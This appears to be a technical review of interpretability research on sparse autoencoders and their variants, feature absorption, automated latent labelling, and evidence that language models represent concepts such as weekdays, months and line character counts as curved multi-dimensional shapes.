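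$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h = \sum_i f_i\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry $f_i$, together with its dictionary direction $d_i$, is a latent. The directions usually have length 1, and there are often 16 to 64 times as many latents as dimensions. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ acts as a probe vector, used to compute the latent's value, and $d_i$ acts as a representation vector. The offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are also learned.

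Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal L = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, penalizes active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and fewer active latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly this version as its baseline.

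A dictionary of three directions in two dimensions is enough to show the difficulty:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0),\quad d_2 = (0.6,\ 0.8),\quad d_3 = (-0.6,\ 0.8).$$

Suppose only feature 2 is present, with value 2, so that $h = (1.2,\ 1.6)$. Let the encoder's rows equal the dictionary directions and its offsets be zero. The three dot products, 1.2, 2 and 0.56, are all positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and the decoder returns about $(2.06,\ 2.05)$, with a squared error of 0.95. Latents 1 and 3 fire only because their directions overlap with $d_2$.

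A negative encoder offset can stop the incorrect latents from firing. With −1.2 in every entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$, the latents are 0, 0.8 and 0. Only the correct latent fires, but at 0.8 instead of 2, and the squared error rises to 1.44. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces this to the ReLU, where the same offset sets both the threshold for firing and the amount subtracted from a latent that fires. Rescaling doesn't solve the problem. Multiplying the second latent's encoder row and offset by 2.5 gives the correct value here, but it gives 4.5 when the true value is 3.

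### Why sparsity should help with overlapping directions

With more directions than dimensions, several combinations can produce the same activation. In the example,

$$h = 2\,d_2 = 2.4\,d_1 + 2\,d_3 .$$

Both sums rebuild $h$ perfectly, so they have the same reconstruction error. The L1 penalty favors the one whose latent values add up to 2 rather than 4.4. If features are rarely active together, that sum is also more likely to be the true one, which is the main reason to expect an SAE to undo superposition.

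However, the same activation would arise if features 1 and 3 really were present with values 2.4 and 2, and then the penalty would select the wrong answer. Classical results on sparse coding say when this can't happen. Let $\mu$ be the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two dictionary directions. If at most $k$ features are active and

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1},$$

no other combination of $k$ or fewer directions gives the same activation. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, build on this condition. The toy dictionary has $\mu = 0.6$, which is safe for one active feature but not for two.

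Real dictionaries don't come close to meeting the condition. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, a typical dictionary size for the small open model Gemma 2 2B, the largest cosine is about 0.13. The guarantee therefore holds only up to four active features, while SAEs for this model commonly use between 20 and 320 latents per token. Like the bounds on linear readout, the guarantee covers the worst case, and typical activations may be much easier. It also assumes a known dictionary and an ideal search for the sparsest sum, whereas an SAE has to learn its dictionary and its encoder makes a single pass. Whether SAEs recover real features therefore has to be tested mostly by experiment.

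### How the variants differ

The L1 penalty makes the values of active latents too small, an effect called shrinkage. If only latent 2 is active in the example and $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss is $(2-f_2)^2 + 0.4f_2$, which is smallest at $f_2 = 1.8$ rather than 2. Gao and colleagues confirmed the effect by holding the set of active latents fixed and re-optimising their values, which rose on average in SAEs trained with the L1 penalty.

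Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replace the ReLU with the JumpReLU, which sets a value to zero if it is below the latent's own threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A threshold of 1.3 turns the toy readings of 1.2, 2 and 0.56 into the correct values of 0, 2 and 0. They also penalize the number of active latents, known as L0, instead of the sum of their activations. Because this count changes in jumps, it has no slope that ordinary training can use, so they estimate one from activations close to the threshold.

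TopK, the variant that Gao and colleagues favour, keeps the $k$ largest latents and needs no penalty. With $k=1$ it also solves the toy example. They concede that using exactly $k$ latents for every token is probably not ideal. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps the $n\times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ activations, so some tokens get more latents than others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this rule so that the latents for one token don't depend on the other tokens in the batch. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), TopK in effect sets a separate penalty for activating a latent on each input, while BatchTopK sets one for the whole batch.

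The choice of activation function also affects which features an SAE can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) examines the region of activation space in which a latent fires. With ReLU or JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a hyperplane, so a latent can match a concept only if a hyperplane separates that concept from everything else. A TopK latent fires only if its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest, so its region depends on angles and can match some concepts that no hyperplane separates. But because $k$ is fixed, TopK suits only concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions.

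| Variant | Limit on active latents | What it assumes about features |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | A charge on the sum of the latent values | A hyperplane separates each feature from the rest |
| JumpReLU | A charge per active latent, with a threshold for each | The same, and a clear gap between present and absent |
| TopK | Exactly $k$ per token | Features differ in angle, and every token has equally many |
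| BatchTopK | $k$ per token on average | The number varies, but one cutoff suits all tokens |
| Matryoshka | Usually BatchTopK, with nested dictionaries | General features have more specific ones beneath them |

Choosing a sparse autoencoder by matching its assumptions to the data is unreliable, though. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK found 43% and the rest found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK did best even though the number of active features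 varied from sample to sample, which violates its assumption that the number is fixed. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a hard limit leaves less room for alternative solutions.

Their test is hard. By the rule from compressed sensing, 20 active features out of 3,200 need roughly $20\log(3200/20)\approx 100$ dimensions even with a good non-linear decoder, and the data had exactly 100. A real layer has far more spare dimensions. Still, the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong.

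### Naming latents and testing them

The directions in a trained SAE are numbered but not labeled. Because there can be thousands or millions of latents, researchers leave most of the labeling to a language model, which reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short explanation. A language model given only that explanation then predicts which other passages will make the latent fire, and the accuracy of its predictions is the label's score. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) did this for 1,000 latents per SAE in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

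A label that is too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues give the example of a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" scored well because it covered every case in which the unit fired, although it also covered many in which the unit did not fire. The scoring method gave too much weight to recall, the share of real firings that the label predicts, and too little to precision, the share of predicted firings that are real. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to grow with larger dictionaries, whose latents are more specific. Good scores also don't prove that training found anything, since SAEs with partly random components score nearly as well.

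A label describes when a latent fires, but not whether the model uses its direction. To test this, researchers subtract $f_i d_i$ from the activation to remove the latent's contribution, or add a multiple of $d_i$ to strengthen it, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The best-known example is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Lee and colleagues recount that strengthening it steered the model's text towards the bridge.

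Gao and colleagues removed single latents in the small model GPT-2 and measured how widely the effect spread over the scores for possible next tokens. Removing one latent had an effect equivalent to changing 10 to 14% of the scores, compared with 60% for removing one coordinate of the residual stream. By this measure, latents are better units than coordinates, but removing a latent still affects far more than a handful of tokens.

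### Larger dictionaries and their uses

In 2024 researchers trained SAEs on leading commercial models. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained one with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and found latents related to deception, sycophancy and security flaws in code. Only 12 million of the latents were alive; the others had stopped firing. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. They initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder and added a loss term to get dead latents firing again, which kept the share of dead latents down to 7%.

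"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports that reconstruction error falls as a power law as training compute grows, and that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error. Larger dictionaries were also generally better at matching known features such as sentiment. However, replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions worsened its predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so the SAE missed a good deal of the information GPT-4 uses. The paper also notes that lower error is not always progress. With unlimited latents and $k=1$, an SAE could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each its own direction, without explaining anything about them.

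Most researchers can't train SAEs at this scale, so open releases matter. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) provided hundreds of SAEs for the layers of the Gemma 2 models, in several sizes and sparsity levels. SAEBench, a benchmark from the same period, includes six SAE variants trained on the same data, so researchers can compare them directly.

Researchers have since applied SAEs well beyond text. Hindupur and colleagues cite latents in protein models that correlate with binding sites. Bhalla and colleagues, most of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, list successes that include debugging deployed models and discovering candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetics, the chemical marks that regulate genes. A latent can reveal a pattern that the model has learned, but researchers need new biological data to establish that the pattern indicates disease.

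Comparisons with simpler methods have been less encouraging. Korznikov and colleagues cite two 2025 evaluations in which SAEs underperformed on practical tasks. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from spelling, a task with known answers.

### Splitting and absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 2B for the first letters of words. They trained a logistic regression probe for each letter, then searched each Gemma Scope SAE for the latent that best matched the probe. No SAE's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did.

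One cause is feature splitting, in which one general latent is replaced by several specific ones. In one SAE, one latent fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues consider this fairly harmless because both latents are easy to find and a user can combine them.

Feature absorption is more serious. In layer 3, a latent that appeared to stand for "starts with S" fired on most such words but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but removing only the part of it orthogonal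 to the probe's direction had no significant effect. The model was still using "starts with S", but the SAE had moved it into the latent for "short".

This outcome lowers the training loss. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ is the direction for everything else about "short". The activation for "short" is then $s+t$. An SAE with separate latents for $s$ and $t$ activates both, with a total value of 2. An SAE whose second latent points along $s+t$ activates only that latent, with a value of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but the second SAE has a lower sparsity penalty, whether the penalty is on the total value or the number of active latents. To keep the first latent off for "short", the encoder only has to compute it as the dot product with $s-t$, which is 1 for other S-words and 0 for "short".

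Chanin and colleagues tested when absorption occurs using artificial data. An SAE recovered four perpendicular features perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE merged the two by absorption. So optimizing for sparsity can fail to recover the features even if every feature is a direction and few are active at once. The argument for sparsity holds only if features also don't form hierarchies, and many do, since every comma is a punctuation mark and every poodle is a dog.

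Absorption appeared in every language model SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 and Llama 3.2, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. This is evidence against the hope that scale alone will improve SAEs. It also matters for safety, because a latent for deception might look reliable on every example a researcher inspects and still fail to activate on a particular kind of deception.

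A related fault affects features that are independent but often occur together. An SAE can learn one latent for "red triangle" instead of two for "red" and "triangle". Training a second SAE on the directions of the first can break up some of these compounds. Chanin and colleagues cite a latent for "Einstein" that split into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), some superposition remains in the dictionary.

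### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues try to prevent absorption by changing the loss. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, orders its latents and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. Leaving out a small term for dead latents, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = \sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\Big\lVert h - \Big(\sum_{i\le m} f_i\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}}\Big)\Big\rVert^2,$$

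where $\mathcal M$ is a list of dictionary sizes. For Gemma 2 2B they used 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Suppose the smallest dictionary has room for "starts with S" but not for "short". If the first latent fires on "short", the smallest dictionary's squared error is 1, because only $t$ is missing. If it doesn't fire, the error is 2. Absorption now increases this error, and a later latent can add just $t$.

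On the first-letter test, with an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed about one latent per letter instead of three. It was also better at isolating concepts, for example at removing gender from a classifier meant to recognise professions. As the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 16,000 to 65,000 latents, its results improved or held steady on almost all measures, while those of other variants often got worse. However, it took about 50% longer to train and its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%.

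Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce absorption, the fault they were designed to fix, but there is weaker evidence that they find the right features in general. The absorption rate was measured on spelling, where the general feature is common and easy to define. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, which had no hierarchy, the Matryoshka SAE recovered a few more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most frequent ones. Nesting also favors the features that most reduce reconstruction error, so a rare general feature, such as deception, may not get into the small dictionaries at all.

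### The case for using them anyway

The best argument for SAEs is that they can find features nobody thought to look for. An SAE describes any activation using a few entries from one fixed dictionary, and each entry comes with example texts and a direction that a researcher can add or remove. A simple change to the loss also removed most absorption, which researchers had come to regard as a basic limit of SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues find this encouraging, because other faults may have simple remedies too.

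An SAE's dictionary doesn't have to be complete or unique to be useful for discovery. SAEs trained from different random seeds learn partly different latents, and an SAE may split a curved shape among several latents. These limitations matter little to a biologist looking for one promising marker, because a laboratory test will expose a bad suggestion. They matter more to someone certifying that a model has no feature for deception, because a feature missing from the dictionary can't be tested.

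## The view that features are curved shapes

Some researchers argue that networks lay out the values of many concepts along circles, curves and surfaces, each inside a small subspace. A single direction suits a concept that is present to a greater or lesser degree, but the days of the week form a cycle, with Monday as close to Sunday as it is to Tuesday. Seven points along a line can't reproduce this cycle, and seven perpendicular directions would put every day equally far from every other.

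Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, the first essay in *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), argues most forcefully that features are curved shapes. It calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable" and lists many examples, including days, months and numbers in language models, colours in image models and the tree of life in a model of genomes. Its own example is a small network that predicts the next frame of a simulated car in a valley. The network's activations for different car positions form a curved string. When Goodfire moved an activation along the string, the car in the predicted frame moved smoothly over the hillside. Moving the activation in a straight line between two positions garbled the picture or made the car jump.

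Modell and colleagues gave the view a more formal basis in 2025, according to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026). Modell's group proposed that the cosine between two activations reflects how close the corresponding values are on the underlying shape. For hues, dates and years, they found curves that bend back and forth through several dimensions, somewhat like the seam on a baseball.

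### A circle that doesn't split into two directions

Two coordinates are enough to describe any circle in a plane, so a sceptic could say that a circle is just two ordinary features side by side. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test for this. Take a feature with several coordinates, rotate and shift them in any way, and split them into two groups, $a$ and $b$. The feature is reducible if some rotation and split meets one of two conditions:

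- $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude are roughly like this.
- The inputs fall into two groups that don't overlap, one of which takes up fewer dimensions. Dog breeds are like this if each breed has its own axis and only one breed is present at a time.

A circle fails the first condition. Its coordinates are $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, and if one of them is 1, the other has to be 0. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because a circle stays the same when rotated about its center.

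The second condition is more awkward. Read literally, it would make seven exact points reducible, since a line through two of them already holds two sevenths of the probability. Engels and colleagues therefore replaced both conditions with scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between $a$ and $b$ over all rotations, so it is zero when some rotation makes them independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line,

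$$M_\varepsilon(f)=\max_{v,\,c}\ P\Big(|v\cdot f+c|<\varepsilon\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(v\cdot f+c)^2\big]}\Big),$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. If the days are equally common and form a regular heptagon, no band holds more than two of them, which gives an index of about 0.29. For two features that are never active together, one band along an axis holds at least half the points.

To search for such features, Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder latents whose dictionary directions had high cosine similarity. A sparse autoencoder could represent a circle with two directions that span its plane, but both latents would then have to fire for most points on the circle. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the dictionary tends to contain many similar directions around the circle instead. For each of 1,000 groups from GPT-2, they rebuilt the activations from that group alone and computed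 the two scores.

Three groups held the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, with each set in order around a circle. They ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the scores. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, also had circles for days and months. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other interpretable shapes. Such shapes may be rare or need more than two dimensions, or the grouping may have missed them.

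### Changing the day in date arithmetic

The scores only describe how activations are distributed. To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of seven days and seven durations, and a similar set for months. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the 49 day problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it solved only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give.

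They then changed the activation at the word for the starting day. With a linear probe they found the plane in which day number $\alpha$ lies closest to

$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big).$$

They moved the activation to the point for another day and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. If the plane encodes the day, the model should answer as if the prompt had named the other day. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as copying the whole activation from a prompt with that day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17 of Mistral, where the model copies the day to the last token.

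The circle from the sparse autoencoder also worked, although it hadn't been fitted to date arithmetic. At layer 8 of Mistral, it put the new answer's score 2.01 above the old one's on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted plane. At layer 6, the plane fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect, but the sparse autoencoder's plane still gave a gap of 2.32. Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle and found that the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

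These experiments are good evidence that a two-dimensional subspace carries the starting day. They are weaker evidence that the model uses the circular arrangement in its computation, because a later layer could also use the seven points as entries in a lookup table. GPT-2's failure also means that a model can have a neat circle without being able to do anything obvious with it.

### Counting the characters in a line

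Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, provide an example in which the shape matters more. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to work out how many characters the current line already contains, compare that with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. When the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

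A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of its variance took six dimensions. A single direction can predict the count well even though the curve also bends in other directions, just as height alone shows how far up a spiral staircase someone is.

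They suggest that the curve is a compromise. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use too many dimensions. If the counts all lay along a single straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to distinguish or the largest counts would need enormous activations. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbours apart while all the activations stay about the same length.

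The curve also permits a kind of comparison that a line doesn't. An attention head multiplies the current token's activation by one learned matrix and an earlier token's activation by another, and the dot product of the results determines how much the head attends to the earlier token. Suppose, as a simplification, that both the character count $i$ and the line width $k$ lie on a circle, with an angle of $\varphi$ per character. If the head's matrices rotate the count forward by $m$ characters, the dot product is

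$$\cos\big(\varphi\,(k-i-m)\big),$$

which is largest when exactly $m$ characters remain. With $\varphi = 2°$ and $m=5$, a count of 45 in a line of 50 gives 1, and so does a count of 75 in a line of 80. A count of 20 in a line of 50 gives only 0.64. If the counts lay along a single direction, the dot product would be proportional to $i\cdot k$. It would keep growing with both numbers and would have no peak near the end of the line.

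Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do roughly this. In the residual stream, the cosines between the probe vectors for count and width were at most about 0.25, and were highest where the two values were equal. After a head's matrices were applied, the highest cosine was close to 1 and occurred where the count was slightly below the width. One head isn't enough to tell how many characters remain, because its response falls on both sides of the peak. One head, for example, responded almost identically to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads use different rotations, and the heads' combined output distinguishes the whole range. Later in the model, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a hyperplane can separate words that fit from words that don't.

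Interventions supported this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer worsened predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count in that subspace with another changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also noticed that heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend instead to "@@", a marker used in files that list code changes. As expected from this account, placing "@@" in ordinary prose, without changing the line's length, diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

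This is stronger evidence for a useful shape than the weekday interventions, because it includes the operation that later components perform on the shape. But it comes from a single task with a known numerical variable. The first clue also came from dictionary latents, ten of which fire over overlapping stretches of the curve, after Gurnee and colleagues had made little progress starting with probes alone. They regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, and argue that the curve is simpler when researchers can find it.

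### Shapes that theory predicts in advance

In the cases so far, researchers found a shape and then explained it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, worked out the shape first. They generated training data with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit tokens as they go. Someone who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. This list of probabilities is a belief state, written $\eta$. After token $x$ it becomes

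$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where entry $(i,j)$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In one process, the first state always emits 0, the second always emits 1, the third emits either at random, and then the cycle repeats. Before an observer sees any token, the belief state is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$. A 1 must have come from the second or third state, and the second was twice as likely to produce it, so after the process moves on, the belief state is $(\tfrac13,0,\tfrac23)$. If a 0 follows, it becomes $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$. Both tokens are now equally likely to come next, as they were at the start, but the two belief states imply different probabilities for later tokens. If the next token is a 1, the observer knows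 that the process has moved to the third state, whereas after a 1 at the start, it could have been in the first or the third.

With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the possible points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 and used linear regression to look for a plane in its 64-dimensional activations that matched the predicted points. The projected activations closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and plotted the rest. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which activation, the projection collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression couldn't have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

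A second process has several belief states with the same next-token probabilities. For this process, the distances between activations matched the distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The model kept distinctions that it would need only for later tokens. Researchers had to combine the activations from all layers to see these distinctions, since the last layer can discard whatever doesn't affect the next token.

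Belief states are only partly an example of curved shapes, because the fractal they form lies in a flat triangle and linear regression can find it. Belief states are evidence that a representation can need several dimensions at once, and that its layout in those dimensions can follow from the structure of the data.

The theory permits two layouts for a world with several independent parts. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) combined five processes, each with a three-dimensional state, into one stream of 432 possible tokens that gave no sign of there being five processes. A model could track the probability of every combination of states, which takes $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, or track each process in its own subspace, which takes $5\times2=10$. If the processes are independent given the tokens, the smaller layout loses no information.

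During training, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance fell to about 10, while the full joint layout would have needed 135. The model's activations had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint layout, but models with 480 gave similar results. When the processes were not quite independent, the models still learned the separate layout first, even though this made them somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions later. For this kind of data, then, training does part of the disentangling by itself. It separates whole subspaces, but each contains a two-dimensional pattern with no preferred axes.

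### Where the shapes come from

Natural text doesn't come with a known hidden process, but it has statistical regularities that can produce the same kind of result. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start with word vectors, which depend only on how often words occur near each other. For words $i$ and $j$, the relevant quantity is approximately

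$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two appear together and $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$. It is positive for pairs that occur together more often than chance. Word-vector training recovers the leading eigenvectors of this matrix, the vectors that the matrix only stretches, and scales each by the square root of its stretching factor, the eigenvalue.

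Suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are around the year. January then relates to February as June does to July, and $M_{ij}=C(i-j)$ for some function $C$ that is the same in both directions and repeats every 12 months. Each row of the 12 by 12 matrix is the row above it shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves. To check this, multiply the matrix by the vector with entries $\cos(2\pi kj/12)$. The entry for month $i$ is

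$$\sum_{s=0}^{11} C(s)\cos\frac{2\pi k(i+s)}{12}=\lambda_k\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{12},\qquad \lambda_k=\sum_{s=0}^{11}C(s)\cos\frac{2\pi ks}{12}.$$

The sine terms cancel because every step forward has a matching step back. The same calculation works for sines, with the same $\lambda_k$.

For a concrete case, let the association halve with every month of separation, so that $C$ is $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac14$ and so on down to $\tfrac1{64}$ at six months. Then $\lambda_0\approx2.95$, $\lambda_1\approx1.98$, $\lambda_2\approx0.98$ and $\lambda_3\approx0.61$, and the rest are smaller. The eigenvector for $\lambda_0$ is constant, so it shifts all months equally and disappears when one subtracts the average month. The next two are a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle per year. On these two axes, month $j$ lies at

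$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\lambda_1}{6}}\ \Big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{12}\Big),$$

which is a circle with the months in order. In this example it accounts for about 44% of the variance among the months. The faster waves account for the remainder and bend the circle into further dimensions. Karkada and colleagues derive a similar result for historical years, which don't wrap around and so form an open curve. In their account, the ripples that other researchers had seen are these faster waves.

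Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle after Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.) The circle survives because many other words depend on the season. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the reverse, so together these words determine the months' positions. Adding a few highly seasonal words was enough to recover the circle, but adding number words was not. The proofs cover only word vectors, but the activations of large language models matched the predicted shapes well.

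*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* reports the same circle in an autoencoder with a ReLU, trained to record which of 10,000 words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. There the circle depended on compression. As the autoencoder gained dimensions, the vectors for the months became perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

The same paper distinguishes this from another way shapes arise. In the autoencoder, each month is a separate feature that may be present or absent, and the circle is an arrangement of twelve representation vectors. Other networks need to compute the position itself. One small network learned to give the direction from one American city to another. Its training data contained no correlations between cities for it to exploit, yet a linear probe could read the coordinates of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the two dimensions for the coordinates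 lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those two lowered it to 22%.

A circle of months therefore has two possible explanations. The model may have twelve features whose vectors reflect which words occur together, or one feature whose value it uses in computation. Co-occurrence would explain why GPT-2 has a weekday circle that it can't use for arithmetic.

### Comparing rival shapes

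A plot of the two most variable dimensions can make a circle look convincing even when another shape would fit as well. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025), Tiblias and colleagues try to compare possible shapes systematically. Ordinary multi-dimensional scaling places points so that the distances between them match a given table of distances as closely as possible. The supervised version calculates the distances from labels, such as month numbers, and looks for a low-dimensional projection of the activations that reproduces them. The remaining mismatch is called stress.

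The researcher's choice of distance expresses a hypothesis about the shape. If the months lie on a line, December is 11 steps from January. If they lie on a circle, it is one step away. If they are unordered categories, all pairs are equally far apart. A researcher can run the method on the same activations with each distance and prefer the shape with the lowest stress.

Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the stress scores of different shapes are often close. The method can also only rank shapes that someone has proposed. If the labels are the seven days of the week, it compares distances among seven groups of activations. Those distances would be the same for a continuous ring and for seven separate clusters spaced evenly around a ring, so the method can't tell the two apart.

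### What lies between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues tested whether positions between the days on the circle have meaning. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced this shift in Llama 3.1 8B but concluded that it means little. The shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

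When Gupta and colleagues varied the hour in "It was {time} on {day}", 99.8% of the variation between hours fell outside the weekday plane. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along the part of the late–early difference outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours.

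Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed near the angle of one of the two days and moved inwards as the sentence became less certain. When the two days were equally likely, the activations were 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain.

Gupta and colleagues then fitted a smooth closed curve through the averages for the seven days and moved activations along it at layer 2. Activations in later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days. The same movement at layer 28, close to the output, produced smoother changes. The regions of low sensitivity also extended inwards and outwards from each day like the spokes of a wheel, which gave the paper its title.

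Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays are seven discrete states arranged in a circle. The time-of-day experiments support this well. The sensitivity pattern is less decisive, because researchers don't fully understand what causes regions of low sensitivity, and part of the pattern came from the scores for the weekday names themselves. Weekdays are also an easy case for this conclusion, since nothing lies between Monday and Tuesday except the time of day. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts, such as colour, for future work.

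### Is a circle a linear feature?

The work of Engels and colleagues set off a debate about what "linear" means. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in 2024 that a feature can have several dimensions and still be linear, provided that features combine by addition and that a feature's vector grows longer as the feature becomes more intense. One way to write this is

$$h=\sum_i s_i\,V_i\,g_i(\theta_i),$$

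where $s_i$ is the intensity of feature $i$, $\theta_i$ is its value, $g_i(\theta_i)$ is the corresponding point on its shape, and the matrix $V_i$ places that shape in activation space. A one-dimensional feature is the special case in which the shape is a single point, so that $V_i\,g_i$ is always the same representation vector $w_i$. For the day of the week, $g_i$ has seven values around a circle.

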